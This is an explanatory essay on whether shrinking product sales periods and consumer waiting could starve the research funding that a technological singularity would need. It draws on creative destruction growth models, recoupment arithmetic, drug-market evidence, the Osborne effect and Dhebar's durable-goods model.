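# Consumer Demand and Research Funding as Limits on a Technological Singularity

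## The objection: research lives on sales, and faster research shortens sales

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow or control. The word had something like this sense by 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the "essential singularity" it seemed to be approaching. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

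Most people got the term "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His 1993 essay, reprinted in a later anthology as *Technological Singularity* (2013), opens with the acceleration of technological progress through the twentieth century. It then argues that a break is coming because technology will soon create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Vinge did not mean that anything would become infinite, and in 1998 he said the word's suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness.

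The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from trend lines instead. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that technological progress is exponential because each generation of tools helps people build the next. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on these forecasts, gives his dates as 2029 for a machine that can do whatever a human can and 2045 for the singularity, and notes that he treats the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The law includes a premise about money that readers tend to overlook. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which speeds up the improvement again.

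By 2026 some leaders of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year.

The funding objection challenges Kurzweil's premise about money. Companies pay for much of their research out of sales. If faster progress shortens the time each product sells, it may leave companies with too little revenue to fund the research that further acceleration depends on.

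### Which kind of singularity needs customers

How much this matters depends on the kind of singularity. Accelerating change, in which technology across the economy improves at an ever-faster rate, depends on markets. In his lecture *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge pictured the improvement of computer hardware as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. The smooth upper curve depended on people developing each technology underneath it, building the factories and finding the buyers. A gap in the money at any of those points would have shown up in the curve.

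An intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes artificial agents that gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, grow more intelligent at a rapidly accelerating rate, and soon exceed their creators by orders of magnitude. This description includes no customers, and the whole process might happen inside one laboratory.

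In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson tests this idea by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself, and it plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then asks what would persuade a venture capitalist to believe this business plan. UberTool has few customers before it emerges, so it depends on investors who are willing to wait until then.

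The funding objection applies directly to accelerating change but only partly to an intelligence explosion. A laboratory has to pay for staff and computers until the explosion starts, and if that money comes from selling earlier products, a collapse in sales could stop the work. After the explosion starts, sales would hardly matter, because the transition might take less than a financial quarter. Vinge suggested in his essay that it might last a month or two.

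### The steps of the objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's opponent in that debate, once illustrated runaway progress with a schedule. Computers as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), when speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration of feedback and said that it did not describe a plausible course of events. The schedule also shows how faster research could shorten sales. If every doubling is a product, the tenth comes out about a day and a half after the ninth, which is too soon for anyone to ship the ninth, let alone earn back what it cost to develop.

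The objection does not need anything so extreme. It has five steps, and each one rests on a premise that could be false.

1. Sales pay for research. The premise is that money for the next product comes from the margin on present ones, meaning the revenue left after the cost of making and delivering them and before the company pays for research. Investors and governments must not be able to fill the gap.
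2. Research shortens development time, which is the time from starting work on a product to selling it. The premise is that design tools improve faster than the design problems get harder.
3. Better products displace existing ones sooner, so the sales period shrinks. The premise is that firms release improvements as soon as they have them, and that enough buyers then choose the newer product.
4. Each product earns less over its life. The premise is that monthly sales and prices do not rise enough to make up for the lost months.
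5. Research shrinks. The premise is that development costs do not fall along with earnings, so that recoupment (earning back a product's development cost from its margin) fails, and that firms respond by spending less.

Of these premises, the one about displacement probably has the most support. A London School of Economics blog post describes research in which the sales of individual products decline through most of their life cycle. Firms need new products to grow, and the new products hasten the decline of the ones they already sell. *The Innovation Spiral* (Trinkfass, 1997) cites an estimate that many product life cycles had fallen to a third or a quarter of their former length over thirty years. Neither finding establishes the fourth step. A firm that replaces its own product with a better one usually keeps the customer, and a product that sells for a third as long can still earn more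 if many more people buy it.

The premise about development time is less secure. Firms in the 1990s were trying to shorten it. *Sloan Management Review*'s *Speeding High-Tech Producer, Meet the Balking Customer* notes that they were designing products so that successive improvements would be easy, and reorganizing their design systems for the same purpose. However, Hanson pointed out in 1998 that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. The engineers' tasks became harder as their abilities grew. If that holds generally, development will not accelerate, whether or not money runs short. This is a separate and more familiar argument against a singularity, but it is easily confused with the funding objection. Someone who presses the funding objection grants that engineers could go faster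 but doubts that anyone would pay them to.

Even if all five premises hold, the objection implies only a limit on the speed of progress, not an end to it. When firms cut research, new products come out more slowly, existing ones sell for longer, and revenue recovers. The pace of research then tends to settle, perhaps after some swings, near the fastest rate at which products still earn back their cost. Firms also keep the knowledge they have gained, so a company that has learned to make a chip more cheaply can go on doing so while it delays the next one. Such a limit would rule out ever-faster improvement funded by sales, but it would allow rapid progress to continue indefinitely.

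### Who has made the argument

The funding objection has no single standard statement. Management scholars and economists worked out most of its parts, and a few writers on the singularity came close to combining them.

The commercial half of the objection was in print by 1990. In *Time*, a paper on corporate strategy, Milling (1990) plotted Intel's European processor sales, with each generation rising as the one before it fell. Milling warned that such transitions can come so quickly that they leave a firm "little time to sell the product" and earn a return on its investment. In the same year Christoph-Friedrich von Braun published an article, "The Acceleration Trap", and von Braun (1997) returned to the theme in a book, *The Innovation War*. The publisher's summary of the book on InformIT likens business research to a military arms race and mentions cases in which customers "cannot accept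 innovation at the rate it is being delivered". Fortune's *Is innovation dead* (2010) also listed the shrinking "tech refresh cycle" among the factors slowing innovation.

These authors worried about firms and said little about the long-run pace of technology. Von Braun's arms race comparison also fits the objection less well than it seems to. In an arms race, each side keeps spending because the other does, even when both would be better off stopping. If corporate research is like that, thin returns will hurt companies long before they slow the research, and the fifth step could fail for years at a time.

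Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr for their theory of creative destruction, the process in which new products ruin the business of old ones. *Sustained growth through creative destruction* (Klenow, 2025) explains that they turned a metaphor into a rigorous framework. Their original paper, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990), contains an idea close to the core of the funding objection: the prospect of a great deal of future research can deter research today, because it threatens to make today's results obsolete quickly. This can happen before firms lose any money, because they only need to expect the next product.

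The rest of the model gives the objection less support. Growth settles at a steady average rate instead of stalling, and that rate depends on the size and likelihood of innovations and on the innovator's market power. An unregulated economy may innovate too much, because a newcomer is attracted by the sales it can take from the incumbent and ignores the incumbent's loss. Aghion and Howitt call this the "business-stealing" effect, and it is partly offset by a tendency for innovations to be too small. Still, the model predicts steady growth, so it doesn't support the expectation that the growth rate itself will keep climbing.

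The early statements by writers on the singularity that come closest to this objection are from a symposium that Hanson organised. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and 13 did. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted comments by eight of them, including the two most relevant here, by Anders Sandberg and Max More.

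Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, described technological development as a loop that funds itself. People want solutions to their problems, and firms develop products to meet that demand. The products bring new problems and possibilities, and everyone who earns a living from the process gains an interest in keeping it going. Sandberg also listed some limits on fast growth. The first was economic returns, since a technology that very few people can afford will stay expensive and earn less than one with a mass market. Others were the time that even advanced factories need for reconfiguration and testing, human adaptability, and the growing burden of knowledge.

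This comes close to the funding objection, but Sandberg was concerned about too small a market, while the objection is about too short a sales period. His evidence on timing tended to count against the objection, since new technologies seemed to be spreading through the population faster than older ones had. Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by the time of the symposium it was no longer a status symbol. Sandberg added that one has to compare how fast technologies spread with how fast new ones emerge. The funding objection depends on that comparison, which he left unresolved.

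More came to the subject as an enthusiast. Kurzweil, interviewing him for *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), introduced him as one of the earliest pioneers in articulating the acceleration of technology. In the symposium More argued that a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" before it could change the world drastically, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades, he observed, before the gains in productivity began to appear, because they first had to rearrange their work around the machines. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. More's argument starts once the superintelligent machine exists. It concerns how quickly such a machine could transform an economy, and he did not suggest that the research leading up to it might run out of revenue. (The writer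 Martin Ford's later argument, that automation deprives customers of their wages, attacks the loop from the side of income.)

In the open discussion that followed, Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that ideas might one day leave the laboratories far faster than society could take them up. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that economic growth had long been limited by how fast people could absorb change. His reply makes the problem sound ordinary, but it also gives the objection some support. If the rate of absorption is already the main limit, faster research mostly adds to the backlog, and products bring in no money while they wait.

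In reply to Sandberg, Vinge predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had spent on the old ones. He granted that the owners of the old infrastructure might see this as an enormous disaster. He also said that anyone arguing for limits based on economic return would have to ask "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". He thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. This is a fair answer for an intelligence explosion, but under accelerating change the buyers are still people and firms with budgets, and Vinge assumes they will be willing to upgrade, which is the point in dispute.

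A simpler reply, which does not require superhuman customers, is that computer buyers have put up with rapid obsolescence for decades. They bought machines knowing that better ones were coming, often at a lower price, and the industry used their money to develop the better ones. On this view, products can have short lives and still earn enough to fund research. But those machines stayed current for a year or more, and buyers who accept that may not accept a machine that stays current for a month.

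## Recovering development costs in a shorter sales period

Whether a short sales period starves research is partly a matter of arithmetic. A product pays for its own development when

yearly margin × sales period ≥ development cost

A product must sell for long enough to recover its development cost. One that costs $100 million to develop and brings in a margin of $40 million a year breaks even after two and a half years. Over four years it earns $160 million, $60 million more than it cost to develop. If a better product displaces it after two years, it earns only $80 million, and the firm is $20 million short.

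Now suppose that whatever halved the sales period also halved the cost of development. The product costs $50 million, earns $80 million in its two years, and returns $1.60 for every dollar of development, as before. The firm makes half as much profit on each product but brings out twice as many. Its research budget stays at $25 million a year, because it spends $50 million every two years instead of $100 million every four. This is well within the yearly margin of $40 million. When only the sales period halves, research spending rises to $50 million a year and exceeds the margin.

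The funding objection therefore holds only if development cost falls more slowly than the sales period and the yearly margin doesn't rise enough to compensate. The difference between the two rates can be fairly small, because it compounds. If the sales period shrinks by 20 percent a year and development cost by 10 percent, a firm that starts out earning $1.60 of margin per dollar of development cost will earn just below $1.00 after four years. If its yearly margin also grew by 12.5 percent a year, it would keep earning $1.60 indefinitely.

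### Costs that do not fall with development time

Faster development is not always cheaper. Two hundred engineers who each cost $250,000 a year will cost $100 million over two years. If better design tools let the same team finish in one year, the total falls to $50 million. If the firm gets the same speed by hiring four hundred engineers, it still spends $100 million, only sooner. The case for accelerating change depends on tools providing most of the speed, but a firm racing a competitor may have to hire more people instead.

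Some costs, such as those a new product can incur for tooling, safety tests or a factory, depend little on how quickly engineers think. Suppose that these make up $30 million of the original $100 million, and that only the other $70 million halves each time the sales period halves. With the yearly margin still at $40 million, the results are as follows.

| Case | Development cost | Sales period | Total margin | Margin per dollar of cost |
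|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100m | 4 years | $160m | $1.60 |
| Sales period halves, cost does not | $100m | 2 years | $80m | $0.80 |
| Both halve | $50m | 2 years | $80m | $1.60 |
| Both halve, except for a fixed $30m | $65m | 2 years | $80m | $1.23 |
| The same again | $47.5m | 1 year | $40m | $0.84 |

The firm can recover its costs after the first halving but not after the second. Even if engineering became free, the product would still need nine months of sales to pay back the fixed $30 million. The cost that falls most slowly therefore limits the speed, and smarter design tools may not reduce that cost at all.

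Memory chip makers faced a rising cost of this kind in the 1980s. Milling puts the investment for a state-of-the-art factory at about $50 million in 1985 and $250 million in 1989. To recover the larger sum over the same sales period, a chip maker would have needed five times the yearly margin. More than a dozen companies made memory chips, and buyers treated the chips as a commodity, so no maker could simply raise its price.

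These figures do not show that chipmakers failed to recover their costs. Each generation of chip held four times as much memory as the last, and production volumes also rose. Even if a new factory costs five times as much and makes the same number of chips, the factory cost per unit of memory rises by only a quarter. The industry's survival depended on selling far more memory each year, and whether demand can always grow that way is a separate question from the cost of the factory.

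Research costs can also be a heavier burden for products with short lives. *Zur Diskussion um die Verkürzung von Produktlebenszyklen* (2016), a review by the German parliament's research service, quotes an engineering dissertation by Thomas Schäfer. He gives typical innovation cycles of seven to ten years for mechanical products, four to six years for electromechanical products, and from under one year to three years for software and electronics. The corresponding shares for research and development are 10, 30 and 60 percent. Schäfer concludes that the products with the shortest cycles have the highest development and launch costs.

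The objection would predict this pattern, but there is another explanation. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so development makes up most of the cost of software however long the program sells. The low production cost also leaves a large margin to pay for research. The comparison covers different kinds of product at one time, so it does not show how a given product's development cost changes when its cycle gets shorter.

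Firms can also use the same development work in several products. The German review points out that Volkswagen, which designed the first Golf as a single object, now develops engines and chassis parts for many models across its brands. It also describes an Audi A4 that the company built only from 2004 to 2008. With new bodywork, the same car continued as the Seat Exeo until 2011. Counting only the Audi's sales period would leave out three years of margin on the same engineering.

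### When the margin arrives

The $40 million example assumes the same margin every year. Real products usually earn unevenly, which changes how much a firm loses when a successor arrives early. Suppose the product still earns $160 million over four years, but in yearly amounts of $64 million, $48 million, $32 million and $16 million. If a successor displaces it after two years, it will have earned $112 million, enough to cover the $100 million it cost. The firm loses the earnings from the last two years, which are less than a third of the total.

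According to Milling, memory chip prices fell steeply as soon as a new generation reached the market, so a maker had only the first months of high prices to recover its research and equipment costs and earn a reward for the risk. He cites a McKinsey estimate that starting production six months late could cut a product's overall earnings by up to 30 percent. In his own simulation, two otherwise identical firms launch a new product five months apart, and the later firm's sales reach only about a third of the earlier firm's peak.

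Early earnings help a firm whose product has a short life, but less so if a successor arrives before sales peak. The LSE post on product sales reports that sales rise for about a year after launch, then begin a long decline. A successor that arrives in the third year takes away only the later, declining sales, but one that arrives after six months also takes away the peak, and the firm never fully uses the advertising and production capacity it has paid for.

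Very short sales periods also raise unit costs, because manufacturers get less practice at making each product. Milling notes that in many businesses, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost per unit by 15 to 25 percent. If the reduction is 20 percent, a firm that makes half as many units before switching products ends with a unit cost 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have reached. Unless the experience carries over to the next product, a shorter sales period therefore reduces the profit margin too.

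High launch prices alone cannot solve this. They bring in money early but slow the product's spread, which delays the learning. Milling preferred to set the price by long-run cost and lower it in the first months after launch, so that the product spread quickly. His paper is better evidence on prices and factories than on development time, because he describes development as getting shorter in the abstract but writes in the text that research and development needs more and more time, people and money.

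### The acceleration trap

Shortening product lives can raise a firm's sales for a while by pulling them forward from later years. Managers mistake the increase for growth, and sales fall back when product lives stop getting shorter. Von Braun called this the acceleration trap.

A reconstruction with round numbers shows why. A firm launches one product at the start of every year, and each product's sales total $60 million, spread evenly over its life. At first, every product lasts four years and brings in $15 million a year. Four products are on the market at any time, so the firm sells $60 million a year. Then the product launched in year 1 sells its $60 million in three years, and every later product does so in two.

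| Year | Sales of four-year products | Sales of shorter-lived products | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60m | – | $60m |
| 1 | $45m | $20m | $65m |
| 2 | $30m | $50m | $80m |
| 3 | $15m | $80m | $95m |
| 4 | – | $60m | $60m |
| 5 | – | $60m | $60m |

Sales rise by more than half in three years and then fall back to where they began, although nothing has gone wrong with the products. Products already on the market had $90 million of sales still to come before the change, but only $30 million afterwards. The $60 million difference is the extra revenue of years 1 to 3, which the firm has received early and cannot receive again. Cutting product lives further, from two years to one, would bring forward the remaining $30 million.

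The damage depends on how much the firm expanded while sales were high. If it always spends a quarter of its sales on research, its research budget rises from $15 million to almost $24 million, then must fall back to $15 million within a year. A firm that hired researchers or built factories for sales of $95 million is in serious trouble. It can postpone the fall in sales by shortening product lives again, which helps explain von Braun's comparison with an arms race. According to InformIT's description of his book, fast development cycles also "often drive products away from customer needs".

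Every product in the reconstruction of the trap still sells its full $60 million, only sooner, so the trap is not a case of failing to recover development costs. It depends on a product's total sales staying the same when its life gets shorter. In the $100 million example, sales per year stayed the same, so the total fell. The trap's assumption fits customers who buy every new product once, as soon as they can. Customers who spend a fixed sum each year behave more like those in the example, and releasing products faster only divides the same money among more products.

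The trap also depends on a fixed rate of one launch a year. Under accelerating change, launches would come more often too, and if each still brought in $60 million, the firm's revenue would keep growing. So von Braun's mechanism shows how a period of acceleration can look better financed than it is, but not that acceleration must end.

The new product may also take sales directly from the old one. *Effects of "Leapfrogging Behavior" in Innovative Markets on the Profit Situation of the Company* (Ewaldt and Harring, 1997) simulates a firm with successive product generations, drawing on von Braun's work. In the simulation, shorter development generally helps until the firm launches the next product before the present one has left the market. The two then compete for the same customers, partly because some buyers wait for the newer one, and research costs rise steeply. Past a certain overlap,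 the firm loses more than it gains from being ahead of its rivals. In the model, an early launch also disrupts the early spread of information through the enthusiasts and dealers who would normally recommend the product to everyone else.

### Displacement in growth theory

Aghion and Howitt's theory of creative destruction expresses the same problem as the value of an innovation. Let *π* be the yearly profit from owning the best product, *r* the interest rate, and *n* the rate at which someone displaces it, so that *n* = 0.25 means one displacement every four years on average. If *V* is the value of owning the product, then a year of ownership brings in *π* but carries a chance *n* of losing *V*. For an investor to be as well off as with money in the bank, the net return has to equal the interest on *V*:

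*rV* = *π* − *nV*, and therefore *V* = *π* / (*r* + *n*)

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a product that earns a profit of $40 million a year is worth $800 million if nobody ever displaces it. It is worth about $133 million if it lasts four years on average, and about $73 million if it lasts two. If development costs $100 million, an investor will fund the four-year product but not the two-year one. The prospect of future research therefore deters research today because it raises *n*.

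In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, the prospect of future research discourages current research in another way. Future research will need skilled workers, and competition for them will raise wages, which will cut the profit of whoever owns the best product at that time.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, use a simpler model of this family in which anyone may enter research. Firms keep entering as long as an innovation is worth more than it costs to find. With *C* for that cost, entry stops when *V* = *C*, and the formula above then gives

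*n* = *π*/*C* − *r*

In the example, *n* settles at 0.35 a year, which gives an average product life of about two years and ten months. Research rises to the rate at which the next innovation is only just expected to recover its cost, much like the speed limit that the recoupment condition implies. If the cost of an innovation fell to $50 million, *n* would rise to 0.75 and the average life would drop to sixteen months, but each innovation would still be expected to recover its cost.

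Growth is zero in this model if *π*/*C* is no higher than the interest rate. With a yearly profit of $40 million, development would have to cost at least $800 million, which is too much even for a product that will never face a successor. In that case, the obstacle is expensive research or a small market, not fast obsolescence.

The 1992 paper also describes a no-growth trap. Everyone expects the next innovation to set off a burst of research that would soon make it obsolete, so nobody thinks it is worth pursuing. The burst would make sense because everyone expects little research to follow it, which would let the winner hold the market for a long time. But since nobody pursues the next innovation, the burst never starts and the economy doesn't grow.

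This is a pure form of the funding objection, but it holds only if people share a forecast in which heavy research alternates with none. If they instead expect research to continue at a steady pace, anything that discourages research also creates a reason to resume it. With fewer competitors doing research, the next product will sell for longer before it is replaced, which makes it more valuable and attracts competitors again. In the example, if no one else were doing research, anyone willing to spend $100 million could develop a product worth $800 million.

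In Aghion and Howitt's model, the rate of innovation stays constant because each innovation raises the profit from the next product and the wages of researchers in the same proportion, leaving the ratio of profit to cost unchanged. For innovation to accelerate without limit, that ratio would have to keep rising. This would happen if tools kept reducing the cost of research faster than they reduced profits, which the theory does not rule out in principle.

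However, annual profit may fall when products come out faster. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the firm with the best drug can charge more than its nearest rival only in proportion to how much better its drug is. Suppose that customers spend $120 million a year whatever the price. A product 50 percent better than the next best sells at one and a half times its production cost, so a third of the revenue, $40 million, is margin. If the product is only 25 percent better, the margin is a fifth, or $24 million. A firm that releases products faster by splitting one large improvement into several small ones therefore earns a smaller margin on each product and has less time to sell it. Trinkfass thought that many of the products appearing at ever shorter intervals were often only incrementally modified. The margin would not shrink if research produced equally large improvements more often.

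These models also differ from the objection in where the money for research comes from. In the models, the firm that owns the best product does no research, since a new product would only replace profits it already earns. Outsiders do the research, and they fund it in the hope of future profit because they have no past sales to draw on. A shorter sales period therefore weakens the incentive to do research. The objection makes the stronger claim that it also leaves firms without the money to do it.

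In *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, Aghion and Howitt have since applied the approach to puzzles such as the take-off of growth and secular stagnation (long spells of slow growth). Their tests with detailed microeconomic data focus on competition between products, which affects *π*.

### How closely research follows revenue

The last step of the objection, that firms respond to lower earnings by doing less research, needs evidence from real industries. That evidence is hard to interpret because more revenue may pay for more research, but research also increases revenue when it leads to better products that win larger markets.

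Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by studying the American drug industry. As the baby-boom generation aged, the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew and the market for drugs used by young people shrank, for reasons unrelated to laboratory discoveries. They measured how the use of each category of drug varied with age, then used changes in population and income to calculate how large each market would have become if those patterns of use had stayed the same. They compared the results with the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved.

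A 1 percent increase in this potential market led to about 6 percent more new drugs. Much of that increase came from generics, which copy existing medicines whose patents have run out. The increase was about 4 percent among the 2,203 new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 percent among the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the United States. The latter group is a better measure of radical innovation.

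The response looks implausibly large because they measured it against the potential market rather than actual sales. Other data suggested that a 1 percent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so innovation follows actual market size roughly one for one, as their model predicted. They caution that the extra drugs may be less effective than the average one, so medical progress may grow by less than the number of drugs.

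This result both supports and weakens the funding objection. If research follows revenue this closely, a fall in what each product can earn should reduce research by a similar proportion, which is what the last step requires. But a growing market will also draw in more research and can make up for shorter sales periods. Acemoglu and Linn review other work on both effects. Amy Finkelstein found that policies that made certain vaccines more profitable led to more clinical trials of new ones, while Michael Kremer argued that too little research goes into diseases such as malaria because the people who have them can pay so little.

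The study also gives some support to the forward-looking part of the theory. The number of new drugs with new ingredients responded most to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Since approval usually comes 10 to 15 years after the research, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies react to changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Companies that anticipate demand that far ahead could also anticipate competitors over the same period.

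But the study varied only the size of the market, not the sales period. It also compared categories of drugs, so some of the response may be companies moving researchers from one disease to another, and the total may have changed much less. Patents also protect a new drug from copies for years, though not from a better drug. A computer maker has less protection and may cut its spending sooner.

### Whether sales periods have really shrunk

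This problem matters only if better research shortens sales periods. The marketing scholar Barry Bayus doubted the common belief that it had. In *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry* (1998), he examined desktop personal computers sold in the United States up to 1992, a period of very rapid technical change. He found that manufacturers were adding models that used technology already on the market, rather than systematically shortening the lives of their models.

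The pattern may have changed after the period Bayus studied. *Beating the Clock* (1999), an article on how computer companies coped with rapid change, gives a product life cycle of about one year in the mid-1980s and about three months in 1999. At a yearly margin of $40 million, a model that sells for three months earns $10 million. That is far too little for a firm that must recover $100 million per model, but it can be plenty for one that assembles new models from processors, disk drives and software developed by other companies. Those suppliers recover their costs across many manufacturers' models, and a processor generation stayed on sale for years.

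In a broader test, reported by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Steffen Kinkel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research analysed 1,157 plants in the German metal and electrical industries. He reasoned that if product lives had become much shorter, firms would have had to bring out new products faster, and new products would make up a larger share of sales. But the share from products no more than three years old fell from 16 percent in 1997 to 13 percent in 2003.

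This is hard to reconcile with the drastic shortening in the estimate that Trinkfass cites. Kinkel's measure has weaknesses, since a three-year window cannot detect a change from one year to three months, and the share can fall simply because older products are selling well. Still, a general collapse of product lives in these industries should have had some effect on the share. The Volkswagen Golf shows how there can be evidence for both claims. Volkswagen sold the first generation in Germany for nine years and the fifth for only five, but a factory in South Africa kept building the first until 2010.

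The German review concludes that discussions of product life cycles should distinguish between the class of product (cars with petrol engines), its form (an estate car) and the individual model. Most reports of shrinking life cycles concern models. But a company can recover a large development cost over the life of whatever it paid to develop, which is often an engine, a processor or a chip factory.

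## Why buyers may wait for the next version

A product can also fail to earn back its development cost because customers delay buying it. Computers, cars and packaged software are durable goods, which last for years, so owners can put off replacing them. If customers expect a much better version soon, sales of the current one may fall before a successor is released.

### The Osborne effect

The usual example of buyers waiting for the next version is the Osborne Computer Corporation. In April 1981 its founder, Adam Osborne, announced the Osborne 1, a 26-pound portable computer that cost $1,795 and came with about $1,500 worth of software. At its peak the company made 500 a day. *Osborne Computer Corporation* (Ahl, 1984) describes what happened early in 1983, when Osborne began to publicize a more expensive model, the Executive. Journalists saw it in locked hotel rooms and kept quiet, but dealers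 heard about the plans and cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1. The company cut prices but sold almost nothing for several months, and it filed for bankruptcy on 13 September. People in the industry now use "Osborne effect" for any fall in a product's sales that follows early news of its successor.

Investors kept the company going with $9 million in April and $11 million in June, but it then failed to raise another $20 million that it thought it needed to rush an IBM-compatible machine to market. For this firm, at least, a collapse in sales delayed the next product.

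Osborne gave two accounts of whether the announcement caused the collapse. In July 1983, according to Technologizer's *The machine, the man, and the dawn of the portable computing revolution* (2011), he blamed the timing of the new model and told the *Wall Street Journal*, "We had an April with no income". In a memoir the next year, he said he had been fibbing to cover up deeper problems. He wrote that the company had announced the Executive on 17 April and shipped it in the first week of May, which would have left customers little time to wait. But the Technologizer article notes that the *Journal* had already reported in January that new models were on the way, more than four months before the Executive arrived.

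The company had deeper problems before the publicity began, losing $1 million on sales of $66.8 million in the year to November 1982. Thom Hogan, who worked there, recalled that it was always ordering parts faster than money came in. *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (The Register, 2005) repeats another story from the memoir, as retold by a repairman who warned that his figures might be wrong. In his telling, sales of the Executive were recovering when a vice president found $150,000 worth of leftover circuit boards for the old model and spent $2 million, some of it on new case molds, turning them into computers.

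Osborne also faced competition from Kaypro, whose portable, released in May 1982, corrected the small screen and low-capacity disk drives that annoyed Osborne's customers. In 1983 press reports reproduced in Kaypro Journal's *Osbourne*, the analyst David Lawrence calls Osborne's early announcement a "textbook mistake" but also says that Kaypro "has really taken the market away".

Dealers probably did cancel orders, since Ahl and the analysts agree on this, but a company with plenty of cash and no strong rivals would have had a good chance of surviving a few bad months. Customers who lost interest in the Osborne 1 also didn't have to wait for the Executive. Many bought a Kaypro or a Compaq instead, so their money stayed in the industry and could pay for another company's research.

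North Star Computers is a clearer case. Around 1978, it announced a disk controller with twice the capacity of its existing one at the same price, before it had any to ship. John Dvorak, who helped write Osborne's memoir, told The Register that sales of the old controller stopped and North Star nearly went broke. He knew of no company that had failed because of an early announcement.

A firm can avoid such surprises by keeping its plans secret. Secrecy helps much less when progress is fast and regular, because customers will expect a better version even without an announcement.

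### The price at which buying beats waiting

An example with one buyer shows how much that expectation costs the seller. Suppose the buyer values the use of today's machine at $500 a year. Next year, a machine worth $1,500 a year to the buyer will go on sale for $1,000. Both machines will be useless after the second year, and for simplicity, the buyer doesn't mind whether a benefit comes this year or next.

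A buyer who waits gets nothing in the first year, then $1,500 of use for $1,000, a gain of $500. Buying today's machine at a price *p* and keeping it for both years gives a gain of $1,000 − *p*. Buying it and then replacing it gives the same gain, which is $500 of use in the first year plus the $500 gain from the successor in the second, less the price *p*. So buying now beats waiting only if *p* is below $500. If no successor were coming, the same buyer would pay up to $1,000.

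The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster improvement, with the successor always priced at $1,000.

| Yearly value of next year's machine | Gain from waiting | Highest price worth paying today |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $1,200 | $200 | $800 |
| $1,500 | $500 | $500 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

Faster improvement lowers today's price, but not below $500. A buyer who will get the successor anyway is paying to use today's machine in the meantime, and a year's use is worth $500 however good the successor is.

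If progress speeds up, buyers have less time to use each computer before a better one arrives. For a buyer who values a computer's use at $500 a year, today's machine is worth at most $250 if the better one arrives after six months, and about $42 if it arrives after one month. A software company might accept the lower price, because it could sell twelve versions a year at $42 and still collect about $500, but a computer maker could not, because the parts alone would cost more than $42.

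Resale helps the seller of the first machine. If the buyer could sell it for $200 when the successor came out, the limit in the one-year case would rise from $500 to $700. But the faster a product improves, the less anyone will pay for a used one.

### Dhebar's demand-side constraint

A seller can respond to waiting customers by changing its prices, so a full account has to include the seller's choices. *Durable-Goods Monopolists, Rational Consumers, and Improving Products* (Dhebar, 1994) presents a two-period model in which a monopolist sells one version of a product and then a better one. Buyers differ in how much they value quality, and each buys when the product offers the best value for money. The model has no second-hand market.

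The result depends on whether the product improves in "present-value" terms. Let *f*(*q*₁) and *f*(*q*₂) be the value of the first and second versions, and let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period. The product improves in present value if

*f*(*q*₁) < *δ* *f*(*q*₂)

so that, prices aside, a buyer would rather have the second version later than the first version now.

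When improvement is slower than this, the seller can charge the keenest customers a high price first and sell to the others later for less, as publishers do with hardbacks and paperbacks. Faster improvement upsets this order. Suppose the second version is worth two and a half times as much as the first and *δ* is 0.9. A buyer who values the first version at $1,000 values the second at $2,250 in today's money, $1,250 more. For a buyer who values the first version at $400, the difference is only $500. The customers who care most about quality, and would normally pay most for the first version, therefore have the most to gain by waiting.

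The seller could try to persuade buyers not to wait by promising that the second version will be expensive, but buyers have no reason to believe this. Once the first period is over, the seller will want to set a low price to reach everyone who has not yet bought. Buyers can predict this, so they wait for the second version.

Dhebar concludes that no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in this case. In other words, the seller has no plan for prices and quality that it will still want to follow in the second period, so buyers have no plan they can rely on from the start. He infers from this "a demand-side constraint on the rate of product improvement", meaning that a monopolist that wants sales in both periods has to improve the product more slowly than its engineers could.

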